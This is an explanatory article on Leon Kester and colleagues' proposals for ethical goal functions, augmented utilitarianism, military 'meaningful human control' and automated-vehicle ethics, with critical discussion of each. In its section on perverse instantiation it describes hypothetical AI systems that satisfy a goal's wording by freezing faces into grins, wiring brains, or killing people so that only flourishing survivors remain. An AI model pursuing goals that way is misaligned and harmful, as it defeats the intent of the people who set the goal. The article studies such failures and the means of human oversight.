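# Leon Kester on ethical goal functions, augmented utilitarianism and human control of AI

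## Leon Kester and the ethical goal function as a means of human control

Leon Kester is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. He argues that a society should write down what it wants from an intelligent machine as an explicit mathematical function, and that engineers should build machines that follow it. Kester and his co-authors call this an ethical goal function. They propose it as a way for people to stay in control of machines when events are too fast or too complicated for anyone to supervise each move.

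Kester trained as a nuclear physicist. His doctoral thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *Investigation of short range correlations in 12 C* (1994), dealt with the protons that electrons knock out of carbon nuclei. He has since spent about two decades at TNO, working on the design of AI systems and more recently on their safety and governance. His most frequent co-author on ethics is Nadisha-Marie Aliman, who has a doctorate in AI safety from Utrecht University. Together they developed augmented utilitarianism, the ethical framework behind the function. Peter Werkhoven, of TNO and Utrecht, helped formulate the original proposal, and Pieter Elands of TNO worked with Kester on its military version. Chloe Gros of Utrecht is the first author of *Modelling Societal Preferences for Automated Vehicle Behaviour with Ethical Goal Functions* (2025).

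### Utility, alignment and orthogonality

A utility function is a rule that gives each option or event a number, so that a system can choose the one with the highest number. Usually a machine cannot be sure what an action will lead to. It can then multiply the utility of each possible result by the probability of that result and add up the products:

expected utility of action *a* = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × U(*s*)

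Here *s* stands for each possible result, P is the probability and U is the utility. The machine computes this sum for every available action and chooses the action with the highest total. Whatever people care about has to be expressed in U, because the machine has no other basis for ranking the results.

Value alignment is the task of making a machine's goals fit human values. The related control problem is how to ensure that people can still direct, correct and stop the machine. Both problems matter more as machines become more capable, and most of all for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at nearly any intellectual task. Kester and Aliman presented several of their papers at the yearly AGI conference, but their proposal also covers much simpler machines.

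The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the orthogonality thesis in 2012. As the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky words it in *Orthogonality Thesis*, agents of any level of intelligence can exist with any kind of goal. If an alien offered a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, because planning takes the same skill whatever the goal. People usually cite the thesis as a warning that a clever machine need not be a decent one. Kester and his colleagues see it as good news for engineers, because if goals and ability can vary separately, society can put different people in charge of each.

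### From procedures to goal functions

In the 2018 Dutch slides *Deep dive AI*, Kester divided the history of AI into three waves: automated reasoning, learning, and awareness (of people, of self, and of culture, ethics and law). Automated reasoning is fast and transparent, but it copes badly with surprises, and engineers struggle to model complex situations for it.

In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argued that nobody can write a procedure for every failure and situation, because there are too many combinations of states and actions. The machine has to find its own response, so people take on a new role, controlling it by giving it a goal function. This function specifies the utility of every possible outcome of the machine's actions and incorporates rules, norms, constraints and moral values. An ethical goal function is one that society or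 its lawmakers set, and it determines how the machine weighs ethical and legal concerns. Werkhoven and colleagues added that the machine must monitor its own condition, so that it can deal with the unexpected, and must understand people well enough to explain itself and agree on joint goals with them.

In practice, the people who write an ethical goal function pick the features of an outcome that matter, decide how to measure each one and give it a weight. The machine uses these to compute a score for any possible outcome, so nobody has to list them all. The hard part is choosing the weights, which raises the question of who should choose them.

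In *Orthogonality-Based Disentanglement of Responsibilities*, Aliman, Kester and colleagues (2019) propose that the legislature should write and publish the ethical goal function, manufacturers should build machines that maximise it, and courts should decide afterwards who departed from it. This "disentanglement" extends to intelligent machines an existing arrangement in which legislators have a say in what a product may do to society and manufacturers work out how it does its job.

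They get there by elimination. A ban on highly sophisticated AI until researchers have solved control and alignment is, they think, very unlikely to happen, and they drop it without discussing whether it would be desirable. Trusting market forces or clever architectures to produce good behaviour would leave each type of machine with its own ethics and the courts with a tangle of responsibilities. Two candidates remain, fixed rules and a utility function, and they have five complaints about fixed rules:

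- Rules for every situation run into the same explosion of states and actions.
- Statutes use ambiguous language, so either error-prone software or a programmer has to interpret them, and a programmer who interprets the law is doing the legislature's work.
- Law leaves trade-offs and dilemmas open.
- Each change in the law forces every manufacturer into a costly redesign.
- Fixed rules give a society no easy way to improve its ethics as it learns.

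With a public goal function, the weights settle the trade-offs, and an amendment changes only the function. The second complaint is weaker than it looks, though, because somebody still has to turn a phrase such as "excessive harm to civilians" into a number. Aliman and colleagues concede that policy-makers may need help with this from trained researchers, for instance in AI and systems engineering, so engineers may still end up interpreting the law while assisting the legislature. Not everyone is so ready to give up on legal reasoning. Lawyers already work with vague and conflicting rules, and Prakken, in *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, compares the machine's problem with theirs and asks which existing models of legal problem-solving a designer could reuse.

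Aliman and colleagues reject two popular ways of learning a goal from data because of the same demand for clarity. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from observed behaviour, but many goals can explain the same behaviour. Reward modelling trains a network on a user's judgements, which produces a black box and lets the user, rather than society, define what is good.

Their own machine is a hybrid. Deep-learning networks serve as its sensors and classify what is in front of it. A second component turns the classifications into a symbolic description of the situation and of the machine's own state. A planner then uses the goal function and a causal model of the world and the machine itself to pick the action with the highest expected utility, and actuators carry it out. Because the planner works with symbols, the machine can explain its choices in terms people can follow. The authors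 would avoid having the machine learn during deployment, and they want specified people always to be able to switch it off.

The proposal depends on this design. Aliman and colleagues need only a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that goals and intelligence can be separated in *some* architecture, and a planner with a separate utility function clearly meets that condition. A large language model does not, because training shapes its abilities and inclinations together in one network, leaving no separate component where a legislature could insert a goal function. The proposal therefore also requires industry to build a particular kind of machine, which is not the kind that has attracted most of the investment since.

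### The military framework

Later in 2019, Kester and four TNO colleagues applied the scheme to the armed forces. *Governing Ethical and Effective Behaviour of Intelligent Systems* (Elands, Huizing and colleagues, 2019) addresses "meaningful human control", the phrase at the centre of the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons. It means that people must remain in control of, and answerable for, what an autonomous system does. Nearly everyone endorses the phrase, but its exact meaning is disputed.

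Discussions of human control usually distinguish between a human *in* the loop (approving each action), *on* the loop (watching, and able to step in) and *out of* the loop. Elands and colleagues think these terms confuse the debate, because they suggest that a single human either is or is not part of a single, unspecified loop. Current military operations don't fit that picture, and they consider them a poor benchmark for human control. Software already helps estimate collateral damage, and its designers have decided what counts as information and what counts as noise. Officers interpret rules of engagement under severe time pressure. Staffs often measure effort, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped, instead of effects. With so many contributors, hardly any single person understands how the outcome came about, a difficulty that political theorists call the problem of many hands.

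Elands and colleagues object to simply programming the rules of engagement into the machine, because no rulebook covers every situation and only a trade-off can settle a conflict between two rules. They grant that such rules are easy to read and that violations are easy to spot. Their own standard is that the machine should make the decisions that qualified people would make if they had enough time and the relevant information.

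1. The legislature writes the ethical goal function. It includes the laws of war and should preferably suit any type of operation.
2. When the government sanctions a mission, it sets the strategic goals together with the military authorities, and the rules of engagement as constraints.
3. The commander turns these into a mission goal function, which must comply with the ethical one. It gives a value to every change in the world that an action might bring about. Each goal enters with a weight, where conventional planning would fix a desired end state.
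4. The machine estimates the present state of the world, predicts what each course of action would change, and selects the course with the best score.
5. It explains that course to the commander, who approves or vetoes it. The commander can also question the machine beforehand about hypothetical scenarios, and can abort the mission if the machine performs far below expectations or departs from its function.
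6. If something unlawful happens, the courts examine the evidence and explanations from the commander, the manufacturer and the machine, and decide who is accountable. The manufacturer answers for testing the machine before deployment.

Step 4 involves a moral choice that is easy to overlook. Elands and colleagues mention that a machine can rank uncertain actions by their average utility or by their worst case. Suppose one action has a 90 per cent chance of scoring +10 and a 10 per cent chance of scoring −40, for an average of +5, while another scores +3 for certain. A machine that ranks by average picks the first action, and one that ranks by worst case picks the second. The two machines accept very different risks of disaster even though their weights are identical. The framework assigns the weights to the legislature and the commander but does not specify who chooses the ranking method.

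Step 1 also has a gap. If a mission has to start before the legislature has supplied an ethical goal function, the commander may write the ethical and legal part himself and let the legislature evaluate it, so the separation of powers lapses in urgent missions, where it would have been most useful.

Elands and colleagues also offer a compromise to those who favor fixed rules. Engineers could hard-code some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as red lines that the machine may not cross whatever the score. The machine would sometimes miss the best-scoring action, but people would understand it faster and trust it more. The compromise also fixes a defect in weighted sums that the article does not discuss. Without some limit, a big enough gain on one goal can outweigh any harm on another.

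Elands and colleagues claim that the framework opens ethical choices to public scrutiny, separates goals from problem-solving, ties actions to measurable effects and puts responsibility at the proper level. There was no evidence for these claims in 2019. They write that all of them "remain to be validated through scientific research", and propose experiments with choice models as a start.

### The SOTEF loop

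A function that a parliament wrote only once would become outdated. The 2019 papers therefore provide for regular revision in light of results, new knowledge and changed values, a process they call a socio-technological feedback loop. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Kester and Elands, develops this into a full method, the SOTEF loop. It consists of four nested loops that run at different speeds. Each slower loop governs the faster ones inside it and receives feedback from them.

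The governance loop, the slowest, supplies laws, policies and principles, such as international humanitarian law or NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI. Today this work happens through committees and debates, which Heijnen and colleagues complain are often one-time exercises. In the design loop, the people involved decide what the machine is for, which tasks and responsibilities belong to it and which to humans, and how to turn a value such as safety into a concrete requirement. The development loop turns the requirements into a tested machine, along with trained people and an organisation that can work with it. Its main danger is that a programmer quietly settles a moral question that the design left vague. The operation loop covers actual use, including configuring the machine before each mission, for which Heijnen and colleagues say methods are still missing.

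They illustrate the method with an invented case. Suicide attackers in cars full of explosives have struck an urban military base for months, and the guards at the gate have almost no time to react. The commander installs rapid-fire guns that can fire automatically within a set zone after a human guard gives the order. Bystanders may be in the zone, and the guard may misidentify a car. The SOTEF loop starts with a legal review of the weapon, which leads to requirements for the operator's screen and for what the guns do when they fail, and then operators are trained. Once the guns are in service, the people responsible track incidents and use them to retrain operators, change the design or, if necessary, rewrite the ethical guidelines.

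The ethical goal function is the centre of the scheme in the 2019 papers, but Heijnen and colleagues list it as one of fifteen methods and functions, alongside choosing training data, training soldiers and putting a fence around the machine's workplace. They also widen the definition, so that a set of logical rules about duties and permissions can count as an ethical goal function. They assign it to governance, design and development, with a response time of more than a day, and leave control within minutes or seconds to other means, such as a remote operator who takes over. This claim is more modest than the original and easier to defend. It is still untested, as Heijnen and colleagues were only beginning to apply the method to realistic cases. They warn that citizens in a mission area are hard to involve and that people find it hard to put their own values into words. TNO has continued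 the research, and in November 2026 its *Safe autonomous systems in an open world* listed new work on methods to identify values, build them into a design and monitor them in use.

### Vetoes and unforeseen cases

The most troubling clause in the military framework concerns the commander's veto. Anyone who intervenes against a plan that the machine derived from the goal function is accountable for disregarding the limits set from above, and may have to justify the intervention to the judicial authorities. A commander who approves the plan can cite the legislature's goal function, while one who refuses it can cite only personal judgement. Under time pressure, approval becomes the safe choice for the commander's career. Heijnen and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of oversight among the ways control can fail, and this clause seems likely to encourage both.

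One reply is that without some duty to give reasons, a commander could override the machine in order to do what the law forbids, and a public function is meant to make that visible. The framework also permits an abort when the machine malfunctions or breaks with its function. But a commander with a minute to judge a strange plan may be unable to tell a malfunction from a correct but unexpected answer. A fairer rule would require reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and would protect a veto given in good faith. An experiment could test whether the clause makes commanders approve bad plans, and TNO may have the means to run one. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* describes a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control. Unlike the 2019 framework, the page emphasises teams in which people stay involved in critical decisions and bear the final responsibility.

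Another worry about fixing weights in advance is that any consideration left out of the function has, in effect, a weight of zero. Elands and colleagues fault rulebooks for not covering every situation, but when no rule applies, a machine could at least detect the gap and stop to ask for instructions. A goal function returns a number for any situation, including those its designers never imagined, and nothing about the number shows that it means little in such cases.

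Aliman and Kester (2022) accept the premise in *Moral programming*. They argue that any framework for controlling AI must be "updatable-by-design", because human knowledge is fallible and nobody can predict what people will learn next. This is right, but an update helps only later missions, not the one in which the gap is discovered. During that mission, protection depends on red lines and on a commander willing to use the veto.

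### Rival accounts of control, and the case for a ban

The philosophers Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven proposed the best-known rival definition, which has two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (2018). "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. "Tracing" requires that an outcome can always be followed back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so the two approaches have much in common. Heijnen and colleagues present the SOTEF loop as a way to put both conditions into practice.

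Kester's scheme is stronger on tracing than on tracking. It specifies what a legislature, a commander and a manufacturer must each answer for. But a goal function reflects the reasons people had when they wrote it. If the commander later sees a new reason, the machine tracks it only if the commander rewrites the mission function or steps in, and stepping in has significant drawbacks under the framework.

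Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons reject the project because they oppose such weapons whatever goals they are given. Human Rights Watch, in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, argued that the weapons could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military gain. It added that they would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing, and that victims would have nobody to hold responsible. Elands and colleagues call the "killer robot" a misconception, since their machine is never allowed to change its own goals. This answers the fear of machines with wills of their own, but that fear is only part of the campaigners' case. The framework has a serious answer on responsibility but offers little help in telling soldiers from civilians, because even a perfect goal function cannot help a machine whose sensors mistake a school bus for a truck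 bomb. Better weights in the goal function would also not satisfy someone who holds that no machine should select a human being to kill.

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023, its member states asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to their review conference in 2026. TNO notes in *Autonomous abilities* that armies are meanwhile deploying autonomous weapons on an increasing scale, for example in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

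## Augmented utilitarianism: judging the whole event instead of the outcome

In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) argue that it is dangerous for an ethical goal function to score only outcomes. They want it to score the whole event, including who acted, what the agent did and how the people doing the scoring react to it. They call this augmented utilitarianism (AU), after classical utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness.

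### Perverse instantiation and its two causes

The argument starts from perverse instantiation, in which a machine fulfils the wording of a goal in a way that the people who set it would abhor. In Bostrom's examples, a superintelligence with the goal "make us smile" paralyses human faces into permanent grins, and one with the goal "make us happy" implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested that a machine that has to make all people happy might lobotomise everyone, or kill everyone so that no unhappy people remain.

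Aliman and Kester find two faults behind these stories. One is a badly specified goal. "Happiness" is vague, and psychologists have richer measures of well-being, such as PERMA, which covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Someone with a frozen face, a wired brain or a lobotomy would hardly score well on all five, so a better measure would rule out those cases.

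However carefully psychologists define flourishing, an empty world also satisfies the goal "make all people flourish". Aliman and Kester add a variant in which a secret genocide continues until the few people left, who know nothing about it, all flourish. They blame what they call the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment, which means scoring future states as a detached observer while ignoring how the scenario affects those who do the scoring. People who write such a function count only the well-being of whoever is alive at the end. When they then call the result perverse, they are expressing an emotional reaction of people alive now, which their function leaves out.

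A simpler repair, adding up everyone's well-being, would not be enough. An empty world would score zero and a genocide would normally lower the total, but a machine with that function could still kill people and replace them with equally happy ones without lowering it. Most people object to the killing itself, and Aliman and Kester are right that a function that scores only the final state cannot represent that objection.

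### The five additions

AU changes classical utilitarianism in five ways:

1. **Scientific grounding.** Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, judged actions by their tendency to increase happiness. AU puts a measurable goal of society's own choosing in the place of happiness. Well-being is the example Aliman and Kester use.
2. **Mental-state-dependency.** The score depends on the mental state that imagining the event produces in the person who evaluates it. That person reacts to the starting situation and the action as well as the result. Research on "procedural utility" supports this, since people care about how an outcome came about.
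3. **Debiasing.** People predict their own enjoyment badly, and their choices are a poor guide to what they will experience. Technology such as virtual reality might let them try out a future before they score it.
4. **Self-reflexivity.** Society revises the function at intervals, through the SOTEF loop, and may replace even the final goal.
5. **Amalgamation.** Virtue ethics looks at the agent, deontology (the ethics of duty) at the action, and consequentialism at the outcome. AU has room for all three, and adds the "experiencer", the person whose reaction supplies the score.

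The authors insist that AU, despite its name, is non-normative, meaning that it does not prescribe what anyone ought to do. If a society wants to maximise expected utility, with utility defined as that society sees fit, it can use AU to work out what it should want a machine to do. The need for such a framework comes from engineering, because a machine that maximises utility must have some function to maximise.

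### From outcomes to events

Aliman and Kester (2019) present the mathematics in a companion paper, *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*. They begin with the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that "only variety can destroy variety". For example, a goalkeeper who can dive only to the left will not stop shots to the right. A related theorem by Conant and Ashby holds that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Aliman and Kester infer that a function must model people's moral intuitions, including the distinctions people draw, in order to respect them. Otherwise an attacker could look for two events that the function scores alike but people judge very differently, such as a death in surgery and a death by poisoning. The inference is more an analogy than a proof, and Ashby's law does not specify which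 distinctions matter.

For those, they turn to psychology, mainly the theory of dyadic morality by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. According to this theory, people find an act more immoral the more they perceive an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim (the "patient"). Broken norms and negative feelings also contribute. In one study, the time people took to call an act immoral predicted the time they took to call it harmful. Schein and Gray think that all humans share this template but that cultures fill it in differently, so two observers can see different amounts of harm in the same act.

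A classical utility function has the form U(*s′*), where *s′* is the resulting state. It has no slot for the agent, the act or the observer. Aliman and Kester replace it with

Uₓ(*s*, *a*, *s′*)

where *s* is the starting state, *a* the action and *x* the perceiver, the person who judges. Strictly, the function also needs a time *t*, because people change their minds. Regular revision stands in for that, much as elections at fixed intervals do in a democracy. The perceiver arrives at a number as follows:

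(1)  Uₓ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = vₓ( mₓ( (*s*, *a*, *s′*), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ ) )

The perceiver imagines or watches the event. The resulting mental state, mₓ, depends on the event and on the perceiver's bodily sensations (Bₓ), prior experience (Pₓ) and present surroundings (Eₓ). The last step, vₓ, turns that mental state into a number. Aliman and Kester draw on a neuroscientific view that the brain builds every moral judgement from these elements and that no judgement is free of feeling.

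Equation (1) shows what a score depends on, but nobody could build a machine with it. The authors call it naive and leave vₓ undefined, although vₓ covers the hardest part of the scoring. To use the equation, every citizen would have to watch something like a film of every event the machine might cause.

### Adding up a society

Their practicable version has each person judge measurable features of events instead of whole events:

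(2)  U_Total(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ fₙᵢ(Cᵢ),  where Σᵢ wₙᵢ = 1 for each person *n*

Each Cᵢ is a feature, or a cluster of correlated features, that science can measure. Person *n* chooses a weight wₙᵢ and a curve fₙᵢ for each one, and the curve may be straight, flatten out or steepen. The inner sum is one person's score for the event, and the outer sum adds up everyone's scores. Aliman and Kester describe this as giving each person one vote to spread over the features. Citizens can disagree about weights and curves as long as they agree on the list of features, the method of adding up and a later test of success, such as satisfaction with the machines. Legal rules can be included as constraints. If polling everyone is impractical, a panel of experts may try to guess what the whole society's function would be.

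In an invented example of the formula, a flood-control system can either order a forced evacuation or only issue a warning. Three voters judge two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The evacuation scores 0.81 for safety and 0.2 for freedom from coercion, and the warning scores 0.49 and 0.8.

| Voter | Weights (safety, freedom) | Curves | Evacuation | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8, 0.2 | both straight | 0.688 | 0.552 |
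| Bram | 0.5, 0.5 | square root for safety, straight for freedom | 0.550 | 0.750 |
| Carla | 0.7, 0.3 | straight for safety, square for freedom | 0.579 | 0.535 |
| Total | | | 1.817 | 1.837 |

Anna's score for the evacuation, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.688. Two of the three voters prefer the evacuation, but the system issues the warning because Bram's preference is stronger than the other two voters' preferences combined. This may be an advantage over majority voting, which ignores how much people care.

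But suppose Bram draws a straight line for safety and keeps the same weights. His scores become 0.505 for the evacuation and 0.645 for the warning, so he still prefers the warning. The totals become 1.772 for the evacuation and 1.732 for the warning, so the machine now evacuates people by force. The shape of one curve has changed the result, even though no voter has changed sides. Adding the scores therefore requires a reason to believe that a tenth of a point means the same to Bram as to Anna. Making each person's weights add up to one does not provide that reason, because the curves can still be steep or flat, and a voter could pick steep ones on purpose. A common scale or a short menu of permitted curves would limit exaggeration, but neither would show that the points measure the same strength of feeling in different people.

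Formula (2) also leaves out the perceiver's reaction to the event, which is part of (1). The perceiver instead supplies weights and curves beforehand, so the mental state is represented only by those numbers and by any feelings that society puts on its list of features.

### The repugnant conclusion

Aliman and Kester also claim an advantage for AU in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares futures with different numbers of people. They compare population A, about 10 billion people with very good lives, with population Z, about 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely acceptable. If, for illustration, a life in A is worth 100 points and a life in Z is worth 1, A totals 1,000 billion points and Z totals 10,000 billion. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare must therefore prefer Z, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

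Ranking by average welfare puts A first again, by 100 to 1. But the average also rises if someone secretly kills the people with below-average welfare, so the secret genocide problem remains.

Gustaf Arrhenius, another philosopher, proved that no ranking of populations can meet all of a short list of modest requirements, such as avoiding the repugnant conclusion and never preferring to add people with miserable lives over people with good ones. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function", presented this result as a warning for AI. Eckersley argued that learning the utility function from people's choices does not remove the problem.

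In *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, Aliman and Kester accept that the theorems are sound but deny that they count against ethical goal functions. The theorems concern impersonal rankings of populations, whereas AU ranks events as particular people see them. Aliman and Kester give the example of people who already live in a world like Z and consider a policy that leads to A. The policy might require most of them to die out or be killed, so A may be the repugnant choice to them. This doesn't contradict the repugnance that people in our world can feel towards Z, because the two groups are judging different events, but an impersonal ranking cannot represent both reactions.

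This explains the intuitions well but does much less to defeat the theorem. If we hold the evaluator, the starting state and the action fixed and vary only the final population, Uₓ does rank populations. If it covers every possible population, it must break one of Arrhenius's requirements, like any other ranking. AU avoids the contradiction by taking the evaluators' reactions as the standard and dropping any requirement they break. Formula (2) is even more vulnerable to the theorem, because it is an ordinary ranking of populations if society's list of features consists of population size and average welfare.

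So AU replaces the question "which population is better?" with "which change do the people alive now prefer?" The new question may be the only one a legislature can answer, but it is not the one Parfit asked. Under AU, future people count only as far as present people care about them. Eckersley warned that any scheme that pools the preferences of existing agents risks such a dictatorship of the present.

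A defender of AU can reply that living people write every law, that most of them care about their grandchildren, and that the grandchildren will be able to revise the function. But revision comes too late for anything irreversible, and it doesn't stop a slow drift. Each generation might accept a slightly larger and slightly poorer population than the one it was born into, until society reaches Z without anyone having approved the overall change.

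### Who votes, and which reactions count

Philosophers outside Kester's circle have hardly discussed AU, so most objections have to come from criticism of similar ideas. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) finds the logic of utilitarianism built into reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward. Two of Roff's points also apply to AU. The first is that nobody can derive what ought to happen from facts about what people value. AU's conditional form answers this objection, because AU is meant only to give a society what that society wants.

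Roff's other point, that designing a reward is already a normative choice, does apply to augmented utilitarianism. Aliman and Kester suggest well-being as the high-level goal. They also imagine a society in which machines and people promote each other's well-being, so that everyone's experiences, and therefore their moral judgements, grow more alike. They hope this will become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". A plan to make people disagree less about morality is at least as normative as anything Bentham proposed. Aliman and Kester could drop the plan and keep the formulas, but they would then need another way to judge whether a function is any good, and choosing one would also be normative.

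The formulas are not neutral either. Seth Baum (2020) points out that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to find. Designers decide whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. Formula (2) fixes these choices in its number of participants, its list of features and its plain sum. A vote cannot settle whether children, or foreigners who live downstream of the flood-control system, should have a vote, because someone must first decide who may take part.

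Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, notes that someone could shift society's aggregate values by changing who makes up society, even through fertility policy or genocide. Under AU, the present evaluators would score such a plan very low, provided they knew about it.

The double sum in formula (2) also merges two tasks that Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*: moral aggregation, such as weighing several values, and social aggregation, which combines the views of several people. Roff doubts that averaging is a principled way to resolve a conflict between values, and suggests that an overriding value such as fairness might be needed to resolve it. AU could include such a value as a constraint, but the constraint would have to come from outside the vote.

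The same goes for prejudice. Roff criticises John Stuart Mill, Bentham's successor, for basing rights on what most people feel strongly about, since this leaves unpopular groups with weak rights. AU makes the danger worse in one respect. Because its goal function records who the agent and the patient are, and how observers from a given culture feel about them, it can discriminate between groups very precisely, which a function based only on the number of people hurt cannot do. Legal constraints could block the worst results, and debiasing might soften some reactions.

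Debiasing, however, requires a way to tell a bias from a value. Aliman and Kester cite a study in which people judged crashes of self-driving cars to be more severe than similar crashes with human drivers, whatever the cause. That judgment could be a sincere moral view about machines that kill, which the function should respect, or a prejudice that simulation should correct. AU has no rule for deciding which it is, so whoever runs the debiasing will have to decide, and will have a good deal of power over the result.

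### The 2022 version

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* dealt with future machines of general intelligence. In *Moral programming* (2022), Aliman and Kester more modestly offer AU for present-day AI, which they regard as a tool, in societies whose members disagree about ethics. They now describe AU as a "scaffold left blank" with places for a perceiver, an agent, an action and a patient. Users or society fill in whichever of these they wish. A single user might adjust the morals of a personal device, while law should constrain a system that operates in public. The result need not be a utility function, since sets of rules and knowledge graphs also qualify.

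The chapter also draws on a broader range of psychology than dyadic morality alone. It cites experiments in which people's judgements combined intuitions about agents, deeds and consequences, and a theory that denies that morality is always about harm. Aliman and Kester give another reason for keeping any moral model updatable. People sometimes solve a moral problem by inventing an option that nobody had listed. Aliman and Kester say that present-day AI cannot do this, so a model fixed in advance will always lag behind.

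This version suits a divided society better but provides weaker guarantees. Every place in the scaffold is optional, so a user who fills in only the patient is again scoring outcomes, with the same risk of perverse instantiation. Aliman and Kester keep one filter, which is that AU should flag formally inconsistent models. They flag classical utilitarian functions as problematic where the stakes are high, because of the impossibility theorems. The filter looks uneven, since a consistent one would flag many duty-based models too. In 2019 Aliman and Kester had noted in passing that Arrhenius's result also affects deontological ethics, and Cato, Harada and Oshitani have since offered two impossibility results against the idea that deontologists can ignore the repugnant conclusion.

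Eckersley had proposed a different solution, making the machine uncertain about its objectives. It would have either a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked, or probabilities spread over several complete rankings. Aliman and Kester object to letting a machine resolve moral doubt by probability, which they compare to throwing dice. In high-stakes cases, they would let only people throw the dice. But they accept uncertain functions provided the machine asks a human when it cannot rank its options.

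## Measuring what society wants: simulations and the experiments with automated vehicles

The results of formula (2) can be no better than the weights people put into it. In 2019 Aliman and Kester proposed that people experience simulated futures and that researchers record how they feel. The first weights estimated for an ethical goal function came six years later from a simpler method, in which students read descriptions of car crashes and chose the less bad one.

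### Living through a future before scoring it

The 2019 proposal builds on distinctions from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Decision utility is what an observer infers from people's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the results feel to them, and it is built from instant utility, the pleasantness of a single moment. Nobody can record the instant utility of future moments, and Aliman and Kester don't trust choices or predictions as substitutes for it.

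Virtual reality offers a way round this. In *Transformative AI Governance*, Aliman and Kester call what it would measure "artificially simulated future instant utility". Adding up the moments of a simulation gives a score for the whole event:

(3)  Uₓ = ∫₀ᵀ uₓ(*t*) d*t*

Here *T* is the length of the simulation and uₓ(*t*) is how pleasant person *x* finds it at time *t*, with negative values for unpleasant moments. Suppose someone feels −8 during a ten-second crash and −1 during a two-minute traffic jam. The crash scores −80 and the jam −120, so equation (3) ranks the jam as the worse event. A designer could fix this by giving extreme moments extra weight, but that would be another moral choice.

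Pleasantness is also a poor measure of approval. Watching a surgeon amputate a trapped driver's leg is horrible, but most viewers would still want the surgeon to go ahead. The secret genocide has the opposite problem, because anyone who experiences it as an uninformed survivor has a pleasant time. The organisers would have to explain what is happening out of sight, and the score would then depend on their explanation. Aliman and Kester also hope that immersive technology will make people more empathetic, but if it does, it will change the values it is supposed to measure.

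They pursued the idea in two papers for an IEEE conference on AI and virtual reality in San Diego in December 2019, *Extending Socio-Technological Reality for Ethics in Artificial Intelligent Systems* and *XR for Augmented Utilitarianism*, the second written with Werkhoven. XR, or extended reality, covers virtual reality and computer images overlaid on real surroundings.

### Cars that may have to break the law

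Traffic is a good test for goal functions because traffic law leaves a lot to judgement. British law, for example, forbids driving on the pavement but accepts saving a life as a defence. A human driver decides on the spot whether a situation qualifies, and the police never hear about most minor offences. In an automated car, software has to handle the same decision, and every offence is recorded.

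*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021), which Kester co-wrote, looks at speeding and mounting the kerb. It draws on a public consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales with 178 respondents. Some would never let an automated car exceed the speed limit, because they thought any tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow it for a few seconds, for instance to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrives. Most accepted mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, but only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving.

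Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. The car should instead compare the risks of obeying and breaking the rule. Its goal function would cover an entire event, which they call "a time integral of a moral event". They want an international body, such as the United Nations forum on road traffic, to design the framework, and national ministries to set the values after public consultation. A car would switch goal functions when it crossed a border. Citizens could try out a proposed function in simulation before the legislature enacts it.

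They reject letting manufacturers decide, because cars of different brands would then behave differently in the same emergency, and the developers they spoke to would rather have clear guidance. They also reject the "ethical knob" suggested by other researchers, which would let passengers choose how selfish their car should be, because a passenger who picks the egoistic setting might cause the death of a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. Reed's consultancy, Reed Mobility, has also taken up goal functions in a policy report.

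The consultation shows that people disagree about exceptions, and a goal function doesn't remove that disagreement, because people who disagree about the kerb will also disagree about the weights. A goal function does let one public decision cover thousands of situations nobody thought to ask about, but a bad weight causes harm in all of them.

### Goal functions and end-to-end learning

Some developers now train a car's software end to end, so that it learns to drive directly from sensor data. In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024), Gros, Kester, Martens and Werkhoven argue against relying on this alone. Their example is GAIA-1, a model by the company Wayve that learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London to predict the next frames of a video. They say such a network can't explain its decisions, engineers can't easily remove bad behaviour it has learned, and society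 can't explicitly write its goals into it. They favour the hybrid design of the 2019 papers, in which a symbolic planner applies the goal function to what neural networks perceive.

They argue in part that deep learning struggles with abstract concepts and unfamiliar situations. This description dates from 2024 and has become less accurate. Their objection about control has held up better, because it applies to capable networks as much as to weak ones.

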